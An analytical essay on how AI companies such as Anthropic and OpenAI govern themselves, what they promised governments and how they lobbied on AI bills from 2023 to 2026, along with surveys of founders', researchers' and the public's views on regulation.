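Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It too is a public benefit corporation. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), uses Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain what this structure allows. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk the wrong person to run a public forum, but he offered so much that refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations.

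Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that this status permits directors to consider the public but does not make them answer to it. So it gave an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a special class of share with which to choose directors. In October 2026, as it prepared to offer shares to the public, it announced that it would also issue a special share to its founders. The resulting chain of control is longer than OpenAI's:

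1. Up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, serve one-year terms. They choose new trustees themselves, in consultation with Anthropic.
2. The Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's directors and can remove them.
3. Shareholders elect the rest. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the founders' single share 50.1% of the votes on this and most other matters, so they can outvote everyone else combined.
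4. The board oversees the chief executive. Trustees who wanted to dismiss Dario Amodei would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them.
5. The founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document.

If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their share, it follows the split among public shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders' share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The Trust's share has no expiry date.

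The power to overrule the Trust has shifted. In the 2023 design, a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust without its consent, and the required majority rose as the Trust gained power. Anthropic wanted to be able to correct the experiment if it went wrong. Fried considered this override the main advantage over OpenAI's structure, because trustees who know that investors can remove them will avoid reckless decisions. According to the 2026 filing, buyers of ordinary shares will generally be unable to affect any vote. This protects the Trust from stock-market investors, but it leaves the power to overrule the trustees largely with the managers they are supposed to oversee.

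It is also unclear who would act if the trustees did too little. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who worked on the design and describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), have said that the company and large, long-standing shareholders can sue the trustees. The Harvard Law Review chapter objects that shareholders may sue trustees who cost them money but are unlikely to sue trustees who let a profitable, unsafe product through. An attorney general overseeing a charity has no such conflict of interest, so OpenAI's structure is stronger in this respect.

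The Trust's appointees eventually became a majority of the board when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis. The four trustees in October 2026 were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a physicist, and Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The first trustees included Christiano, who could have judged technical safety claims himself. His successors have more experience of running institutions, and will probably have to rely more on what Anthropic's staff tell them. The Trust has never publicly opposed the company's management, so nobody knows what would happen if it did.

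### Do these structures drift?

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to abandon social commitments. Suppose a company that avoids pollution trades at $50 a share, and a bidder who plans to pollute offers $60. A woman who owns 100 of the company's billion shares would prefer it to stay clean, but her decision will not determine whether the bid succeeds, so she takes the $60. If most shareholders reason as she does, the bid succeeds and the company starts polluting. Directors who foresee this adopt the dirtier policy first, to raise the share price and keep bidders away.

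Anthropic and OpenAI are structured so that a bidder who bought every ordinary share would not gain control of either company. The Harvard Law Review chapter argues that the greater threat to control comes from "superstakeholders", its term for employees and business partners with large stakes in future profits. They have power without votes because they can withdraw labour or computing power that the company cannot replace, and holding equity makes them want profit as much as any shareholder does. Weiss makes a similar point about informal control, and adds that well-meaning outsiders may know too little to recognise a dangerous decision.

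The events of November 2023 at OpenAI fit this account closely. So does the end of the company's profit caps, which came just as it was becoming valuable enough for them to matter. But both examples come from one company, and loyalty and a badly explained decision also had much to do with the first. The superstakeholder theory also assumes that employees will side with profit, whereas Google employees risked their jobs to stop Project Maven, a military contract. Engineers who are hard to replace can defend a company's mission as effectively as they can overturn it, depending on what they want.

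The structures arguably also still constrain companies. OpenAI tried to end its nonprofit's control in 2024 and failed, because its founders had placed the company under charity law nine years earlier and two attorneys general could use that law. If the founders had started an ordinary company, officials would have had no comparable say, and there would be no committee to delay a model. Fried argues that even a limited guardian can push a company's decisions toward what it wants, as long as it does not go too far. That seems to describe Kolter's committee well. The evidence so far suggests that these bodies can slow a company down when the delay does the company little harm, but the only one that tried to remove a popular chief executive lost.

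### Which sense of "secondary" fits

These founders generally addressed governance early. DeepMind's founders negotiated over control of AGI when their best-known program was one that played Atari games, and OpenAI published its Charter more than four years before ChatGPT. Anthropic is a partial exception because it phased in the Trust's power, reasoning that a young company works best with few people to consult.

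The engineers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed passed responsibility to others, but these founders took on a good deal that would normally belong to legislatures. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it had designed the Trust because laws and social norms had "yet to catch up" with AI. It used this law-lag claim as a reason to make its own rules. The public had no part in choosing Google's principles or Anthropic's trustees.

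It is harder to say whether they thought governance mattered less than the technology. They put governance first in their statements, but whether they acted on this depended on what they would have to give up. Hassabis and Legg stayed at DeepMind after Google refused it independence, and OpenAI dropped its profit caps when it needed more capital. Both could argue that a laboratory without money or computers would have no influence over how AGI turned out. That may be true, but the same argument could excuse almost any concession. Anthropic's founders have made a costlier commitment than most, since each has pledged to give away 80% of their shares. They have been more careful to keep their voting power, and Lichtenberg calculates that the founders' special share would let each of them keep a say in the controlling vote even after giving away 98%.

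## AI companies promise, lobby and oppose bills, 2023 to 2025

In 2023 AI founders who had written rules for their own companies began asking governments for rules as well. On 16 May, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he wanted a new agency that would license the most powerful AI models and could withdraw the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* quotes Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, calling Altman "night and day compared to other CEOs". Altman (2023) was more cautious in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, which asked the government to consider licensing or registration for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities".

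Six days later Altman and his co-founders Brockman and Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wanted an international authority, like the agency that inspects nuclear sites, to inspect the most powerful AI systems, require audits and restrict releases. They also suggested that developers might agree to limit how much AI capability grew each year. Companies and open-source projects would need no licences or audits for systems below a capability threshold.

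The founders placed the systems of the day below that threshold because they thought the risks resembled those of other internet technologies. Quartz pointed out that they didn't say where the threshold was. That was understandable when nobody had a good way to measure dangerous capabilities, but it makes it hard to hold OpenAI to its request, because the company can always say its latest product falls just below the threshold. Altman did not exempt his own company in principle. GeekWire (2023) reported that he told senators to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI.

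### OpenAI and the European AI Act

OpenAI had already lobbied the EU on its draft AI Act. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on documents that the European Commission released under freedom of information rules. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022, and in September the company sent them a seven-page paper on the draft. The Act put strict duties, such as human oversight, on "high risk" systems. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, was not high risk in itself, though customers could put it to high-risk uses.

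OpenAI's paper objected in particular to an amendment to the EU's draft AI Act that would have classed a system as high risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. OpenAI thought labelling such material would be enough. It also wanted to exempt some uses in employment and education, such as drafting a job description. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave "foundation models", large systems with many uses, a shorter list of duties. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now summarised OpenAI's paper as "trust us to self-regulate".

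OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its comments and that the law had since changed a good deal. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, so it is uncertain how much OpenAI influenced the law. OpenAI's lobbying fits fairly well with the founders' post, because both would have spared existing products, but less well with the impression Altman made in Washington. Within days of the hearing, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, a threat he soon withdrew.

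### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments covered only new models more powerful than existing ones and were to last until regulations on the same subjects took effect. Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept them.

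Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and searched for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. To earn the point for empowering its trust and safety team, for example, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or authority. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

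The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%.

| What the companies promised | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Test models for dangers, with outside help | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every listed type of risk |
| Share information about risks | All 16 belonged to a suitable forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government |
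| Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | The average score was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | The average score was 34%, and eight companies scored zero |
| Help people recognise AI-made sound and images | The average score was 92%, but half the companies made no such models and passed automatically |
| Report what models can do, their limits and their safety | Every company reported capabilities, and all but Apple reported unsuitable uses |
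| Study risks to society and protect the public from them | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Apply AI to major problems and educate people about it | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |

Wang and colleagues also report an average of 22.9% for protecting model weights, but their scores for individual companies give an average of 17%. Security is the hardest commitment to judge from public documents, because describing a defence can help an attacker. Some of the companies that scored zero rarely build models and had few weights to protect.

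The scores measure disclosure, so a careful but secretive company would do badly. They can also be generous: Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child safety groups, even though its encrypted messaging prevents it from detecting some abuse. The scores also don't show that the commitments changed anything, because Wang and colleagues had no scores from before July 2023 and, unlike King and Lenox in their study of Responsible Care, no outside companies for comparison. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, against 44.6% for the eight that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already matched the commitments better.

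### Seoul, Beijing and the safety frameworks

At an international summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, leading developers also agreed to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a report that, by late April, three of four major developers had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access to their models.

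The Seoul summit in May 2024 produced a more demanding pledge. The original 16 signatories included companies from America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, and four more companies joined later. Each promised to publish a frontier safety framework, a document stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Each also promised to define a level of risk it considered intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that level. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 had still not published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI).

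In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei, made separate commitments through a national industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and be more open about risks. Much of this resembled what Western companies had promised, but the Chinese firms did not promise to stop development at a stated level of risk.

Three Western companies had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) credits them with inspiring the summit's pledge. Anthropic came first, in September 2023, with safety levels modelled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind the next May. Their promises are conditional. If tests suggest, for instance, that a model could substantially help someone with basic scientific training make a biological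 weapon, the company must add specified safeguards before releasing it. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third safety level to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that kind of danger. The framework therefore led to stricter security and filtering, with some expense and inconvenience, though Anthropic released the model the same day.

Such clear triggers are uncommon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best practice on each criterion would have scored 54%. All 12 scored below 25% for defining how much risk the company would accept, because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure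 them. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" a serious step such as a pause, and it was often unclear who would decide.

Stelling and colleagues all worked at SaferAI, which had helped devise the ideal they measured the companies against. Nuclear operators have also had decades to develop their methods, so the low totals are less informative than the gaps between companies. The study measured what companies had put in writing, not how well it would work or whether they followed it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks. Only Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to commission such checks.

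Companies could also rewrite the frameworks, as Google had done with its principles on weapons. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that weakened earlier promises without a clear explanation. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without similar safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed and to announce the decision publicly. OpenAI's point is fair, since its restraint achieves little if an equally dangerous model is already available. But if every company adopts the same clause, the least careful one can lower the standard for all.

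Even when a company's promise had not changed, people could disagree about whether the company had kept it. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety documentation about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments, while Google called the early version experimental and said it was keeping its promises.

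### Andreessen's case for building faster

Many investors thought developers were wrong to ask for any restrictions. The best-known statement of this view is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published in October 2023. He argued that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations in rich countries are starting to shrink and resources are limited, he wrote, lasting growth depends on technology. He also argued that AI will save lives through better medicine and safer cars, and that anyone who slows it down is responsible for the deaths it would have prevented. He called those deaths "a form of murder".

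This is Thierer's argument about lost inventions in a much harsher form. It would be a good reason to reject an indefinite general halt to AI. It is a weaker objection to safety tests that delay one model by a few months, because any harm from the delay has to be weighed against whatever harm the tests prevent. In an earlier essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen dismissed the largest of those harms, arguing that software has no desires and so will not decide to kill anyone. To deal with people who misuse AI, he recommended existing criminal law and AI-based defences. But if someone used AI to create a new disease, both might come too late for the first victims.

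Andreessen makes a better argument in the same essay, about motives. He borrows an economist's account of the American ban on alcohol, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because they profited from selling alcohol illegally. He compares sincere safety campaigners to the Baptists, and AI executives who wanted licences to keep out competitors to the bootleggers. This is a charge of regulatory capture, and Altman's licensing proposal certainly left him open to it.

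Investors add that rules burden start-ups most, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If a law required $1 million of legal work and testing a year, a company with revenue of $5 billion would spend 0.02% of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $2 million would spend half. A law can avoid this by exempting small firms, as the main American bills did. Investors still worry that exempt start-ups could suffer indirectly, because many build their products on free models from large companies, which might stop releasing them if they could be liable for what others did with them. That is a serious objection to liability rules, but a much weaker one to a requirement to publish a safety plan. Venture investors also have a financial interest in the matter, since they own shares in the start-ups.

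### SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

In 2024 California came close to turning some of the companies' promises into law. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

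OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that it would drive engineers out of California and that Congress should handle national security risks. Anthropic asked for changes in July, including the removal of penalties that could apply before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted many of them, and in August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. Elon Musk, who by then had his own AI company, also supported it.

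Politicians and scholars also took unexpected sides. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) lists the Democrats Nancy Pelosi and Ro Khanna among the bill's opponents, and Lawrence Lessig, who had warned that programmers make law through code, among its supporters. Newsom vetoed the bill in September, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost even though a smaller model might be just as dangerous in a sensitive setting.

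In 2025 Wiener proposed another bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It does not require audits or impose liability for disasters. A company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation remains legally unclear. The law gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary, but it may also give companies a reason to keep those promises vague.

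Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 three weeks before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. OpenAI asked him to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with the federal government. Trade groups lobbied against the bill. Andreessen Horowitz praised its provisions for start-ups but objected that it regulated how developers build AI rather than how people use it. After the signing, Meta called the law a positive step.

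New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained that it was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. Its sponsors disputed this because the bill covered only the most expensive models. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53 and signed it in December.

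| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Andreessen Horowitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Sought changes, then cautiously favourable | Opposed | Opposed |
| Ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, rejected in 2025 | Opposed | Wanted federal rules to override state ones | Supported |
| SB 53, signed in 2025 | Endorsed | Asked for other ways to comply | Critical |
| RAISE Act, signed in 2025 | Criticised an early version, welcomed the final one | Welcomed the final version | Opposed |

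### A change of tone in Washington

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, after Donald Trump took office and revoked the previous president's order on AI safety. According to an automatic transcript from Coconote, Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be to copy Europe with a "heavy-handed prior approval" process. Altman said it would be "disastrous". According to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, he also said that the country didn't need its standards agency to set AI standards, though it might help, and later called for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, found that his testimony hardly mentioned AI safety, though his 2023 testimony had referred to it dozens of times.

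Cruz's question was broader than Altman's old proposal, which covered only models above a threshold. Still, requiring a licence to release a model is a form of prior approval, and Altman's immediate answer made no exception for the most powerful models. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that Altman was representing his business and adapting to the political mood.

Later that month the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters of the ban argued that 50 different sets of rules would burden companies and help China. The Financial Times reported that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied for the ban. OpenAI had suggested in March that companies could work voluntarily with the federal government and be excused from state rules in return. Amodei wrote in the New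 York Times that a ten-year ban was too blunt when AI was changing so quickly, and proposed a federal law on transparency instead. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

Both sides then turned to elections. In August 2025 a political fund called Leading the Future announced more than $100 million in commitments from donors including Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and his wife Anna. It said it wanted a single national AI policy. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own political funds. On the other side, two former congressmen set up a network called Public First to support candidates who favoured AI safeguards, and Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026.

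### Who shaped the debate?

Some scholars think the companies influence policy more by shaping what legislators believe about AI than by taking positions on bills. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, including Altman's first, and grouped passages into themes. Three ideas recurred among both industry witnesses and senators: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must lead because their success protects American values. Leach argues that these ideas made strict regulation look futile or unpatriotic. For example, Blumenthal said a pause in AI development wouldn't happen, though two witnesses at the same hearing had signed a letter asking for one.

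The study shows that the ideas were common, but it doesn't show that senators learned them from industry. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle, before the NVIDIA executive Leach quotes used the same image at the third. The largest estimate of AI's benefits, $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, an academic who supports strict regulation. Leach also doesn't count how often each idea appeared, so it's hard to know how representative the quotations are.

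Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, examine companies' safety tools. They extend Wu's idea that programmers can use code to reduce a law's burden on their clients, and distinguish tools that avoid an existing law from tools that influence a future one. They compare how companies describe six kinds of technology with how each kind helps the companies legally. End-to-end encryption, for instance, protects users' privacy and also spares a company the cost of answering official requests for messages it cannot read. Tests for dangerous capabilities can encourage governments to rely on companies' own conditional promises. Yew and Judge quote Amodei's warning during the SB 1047 debate that the newness of the science of testing was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

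They do not claim that the tools fail to protect people or that companies describe them falsely. Their method identifies who benefits from an argument, which is useful but doesn't show whether the argument is right. The tests were in fact immature in 2024. If Amodei had used this only to delay regulation, Anthropic would probably have kept opposing bills after legislators made them less prescriptive, but it stopped opposing them.

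Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) go further in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, calling the debates over safety and regulation "decoys" that distract critics from the money, data centres and business alliances behind AI. Their warning is useful because no bill discussed here would have done much about the concentration of computing power. But they also argue that even well-meant criticism may help the industry, so it is hard to see what a company or its critics could do that would count against the theory.

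### Hypocrisy, details or different companies?

A company that objects only to a bill's details should be able to describe a version it would accept, and should support that version when it arrives. Anthropic did this reasonably well. It named the changes it wanted to SB 1047, moved towards support when it got many of them, and endorsed SB 53 before the outcome was certain. SB 53 required little new of Anthropic, which already published most of what the bill requires. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. But SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million, so it is poorly suited to keeping out start-ups.

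Much of the AI industry's apparent self-contradiction comes from treating its companies as one. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had never asked for licensing, so they were not hypocritical about it. Meta signed the White House and Seoul commitments, but in July 2025 it refused to sign the European code of practice, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all agreed to.

The charge of hypocrisy is strongest against OpenAI. During the SB 1047 debate, two former employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, complained that Altman had called for regulation and then opposed it once it was proposed. The bill was in some ways milder than what Altman had requested in 2023, because it required no licence. OpenAI's preference for federal law was a reasonable objection to a state bill, and in 2024 it did support a Senate bill to make the federal AI Safety Institute permanent. But the institute's standards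 would have been voluntary, and by spring 2025 OpenAI wanted relief from state laws without asking for a federal licensing system to replace them.

Altman may have changed his mind, perhaps because Chinese models were catching up or because the models of 2023 had done less harm than he feared. OpenAI also signed the European code and welcomed the final RAISE Act, which suggests it did not oppose all regulation. But it began asking for much lighter regulation just as the federal government lost interest in regulating AI, and while its own models were becoming far more capable. The 2023 proposal tied oversight to capability, so by that reasoning the case for a licence should have grown stronger.

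## What surveys say about founders, AI researchers and the public

Testimony and lobbying show what company leaders wanted legislators to hear. In surveys, hundreds or thousands of people answer the same questions, and most of them never speak for a company. Respondents have less reason to please an audience, but their answers have no consequences for them and may not predict what they would do if a rule threatened their business.

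### Founders on taxes and regulation

The best survey of technology founders dates from February 2017, long before ChatGPT. For *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2019), Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra contacted 4,245 founders and chief executives chosen at random from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. Of these, 691 (16%) replied, and the paper analyses the roughly 600 replies from US citizens and residents. The most common type of respondent was a millionaire who had founded a company with about 100 employees. For comparison, the researchers surveyed 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public.

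The founders were mostly Democrats, and 75% had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016. Some 83% favoured higher taxes on people earning over $1 million a year, and 82% wanted universal health care even if it meant higher taxes. But 82% thought the government should make it easier to fire workers, and 70% opposed regulating Uber as strictly as taxis. Broockman and colleagues then asked all respondents to choose between four combinations of views.

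| Group | Regulate business tightly and tax the wealthy for social programmes | Tax the wealthy, but don't regulate tightly | Regulate tightly, but don't tax | Do neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology founders | 17.9% | 60.1% | 2.8% | 19.3% |
| Democratic donors | 62.6% | 34.7% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Republican donors | 2.8% | 20.9% | 1.6% | 74.7% |
| Democrats in the public | 53.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
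| Republicans in the public | 28.8% | 34.5% | 9.3% | 27.4% |
| Millionaires in the public | 31.8% | 30.3% | 9.1% | 28.8% |

Founders were the only group here in which a majority wanted to tax the wealthy without regulating business tightly. Only 24% said they would like to live in a society where the government provided nothing but defence and police, so they were not the libertarians people often assume them to be. The comparison with millionaires is weaker because the public sample included only about 70 of them.

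Founders might oppose regulation simply because it would cost them money. To test this, half of each group surveyed judged whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand was high, and the other half judged whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday. Among founders, 93% thought Uber's practice was fair and 96% thought the florists' was. Among the public, most Democrats and most Republicans thought the florists' practice was unfair. Few technology founders make money from selling flowers, so their answers suggest a general belief in markets.

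Broockman and colleagues found the same outlook among students at Stanford, which produces the most technology founders of any American university. About 57% of computer science students chose to tax the wealthy without tight regulation, compared with 39% of biology students. The students had no companies to protect, though some surely expected to start one. A founder's opposition to a rule is therefore weak evidence of self-interest. Zuckerberg's support for rules was similarly weak evidence that he believed in them.

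Someone who rejects tight regulation may still want some, so the 60% figure doesn't measure opposition to all regulation. The survey also asked whether regulation should increase, stay the same or decrease in particular industries. On a scale from 0 (increase) to 1 (decrease), with 0.5 meaning no change, the published results imply that founders averaged about 0.35 for drones, self-driving cars and internet data. Democratic donors and Democrats in the public averaged about 0.25. Founders were therefore less keen on regulation than these Democrats, but more founders wanted to increase it in those three areas than to reduce it.

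### Whom AI researchers trust

In 2019, 524 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey about whom they trusted to manage AI in the public interest. They trusted international and scientific organisations most. They had moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little in Facebook, Chinese technology companies or national militaries.

Newer surveys used different questions, so they cannot show whether that trust has changed, but they show plenty of doubt. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reported two surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. One covered 1,013 experts living in the United States who had written or presented work at any of 21 AI conferences, and the other covered 5,410 American adults. Among the experts, 47% were more excited than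 concerned about AI's growing use in daily life, compared with 11% of the public.

Some 56% of the experts, and about six in ten of the public, worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would go too far. Yet 53% of the experts had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 55% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly, according to McClain and colleagues' chapter *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*.

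Some 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those at private businesses. The two groups had similar views of the government. Company employees may know about safeguards that outsiders cannot see, or they may be defending their employers. People who distrust the industry may also avoid working in it. The survey data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

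#### Responsibility for what AI does

In summer 2024, a team at University College London carried out the largest survey of AI researchers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from 92 countries. Two-thirds of respondents agreed that whoever creates an AI system should be accountable for what it does in the world. A majority also thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting priorities for AI research.

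This seems to contradict Widder and Nafus's study, in which engineers mostly passed responsibility to others, but a researcher could agree with the UCL statement while thinking of the creator as the company that sells the finished product. When the same researchers described in their own words what worried them most about AI, nearly a quarter mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, all of which happen after a system leaves the laboratory. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists answer for the research and society answers for its uses. They also found that some researchers were concerned about the developers themselves, including their pursuit of profit and growing power.

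Only 4% of researchers named regulation as their main worry, and that category included both too much regulation and too little. Researchers may still consider regulation important, since each could name only one main worry and people can value rules without worrying about them.

*Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report from the team at the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, says researchers wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning in how people use AI rather than in what researchers choose to develop. Jasanoff and her co-authors criticised the Asilomar biologists for much the same preference. In the UCL survey, researchers in companies and universities were about equally likely to say that computer scientists are best placed to understand AI's risks.

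Some researchers may also doubt that anyone could choose a different course. Among those surveyed, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Leach found the same belief in inevitability among senators and company witnesses at the Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024. But in another survey that O'Donovan and colleagues cite, 77% of 475 members of a leading AI association put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of directly pursuing general intelligence.

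### Safeguards by developers or rules from government

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. They asked both groups about the duties of developers and the government. The questions concerned AI systems that can perceive and feel from a point of view of their own, for example by experiencing pleasure or pain, so the answers do not measure support for regulating ordinary chatbots or AI in general.

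Respondents rated each statement from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"). On whether governments should regulate such systems now, researchers averaged −0.09 and the public 0.81. The researchers' average was near zero because they were divided, with 41% supporting regulation now and 40% opposing it. Among the public, 66% supported it.

Researchers supported action by developers much more strongly. Their average score was 0.79 on whether developers should start adding safeguards now, with 68% in favour. Among the public, 85% were in favour.

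Researchers thus preferred self-governance to immediate legislation. Timing alone cannot explain the difference, since both statements said "now". But the statement about safeguards was easy to accept because it did not specify the risks or whom the safeguards should protect. A law would also have covered machines that researchers doubted existed, as their median estimate of the probability that any AI system already had subjective experience was 1%.

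About 78% of researchers rejected the idea that governments should never regulate such systems, compared with 70% of the public. This is more consistent with wanting law to come later than with thinking it doesn't matter. Only 17% of researchers thought developers should never choose to build such systems, compared with 41% of the public.

### AI start-ups and local officials

An entrepreneur might tell a pollster that regulation does more harm than good and still welcome a particular law. For *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 young American AI companies, many of them in health care, fitness or business analysis. The entrepreneurs thought privacy regulation was beneficial and consistent with the value they placed on personal autonomy. They were less uniformly positive about the Food and Drug Administration's process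 for approving medical devices that use AI.

Winecoff and Watkins also found that entrepreneurs' public claims could differ from what they believed. Many valued scientific rigour and disliked the vagueness of the term "AI", which one dismissed as "just a buzz word", but they used it because investors and customers responded to it. The interviews provide explanations that a questionnaire would miss, but a sample of 23 people is too small to show how common each view is. Winecoff and Watkins also sought out more companies affected by privacy and medical rules once those subjects began to come up.

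Local US politicians have become more supportive of regulating AI. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, cities and townships in 2022, and 504 in 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. ChatGPT's release between the two surveys is a plausible cause, but Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out others.

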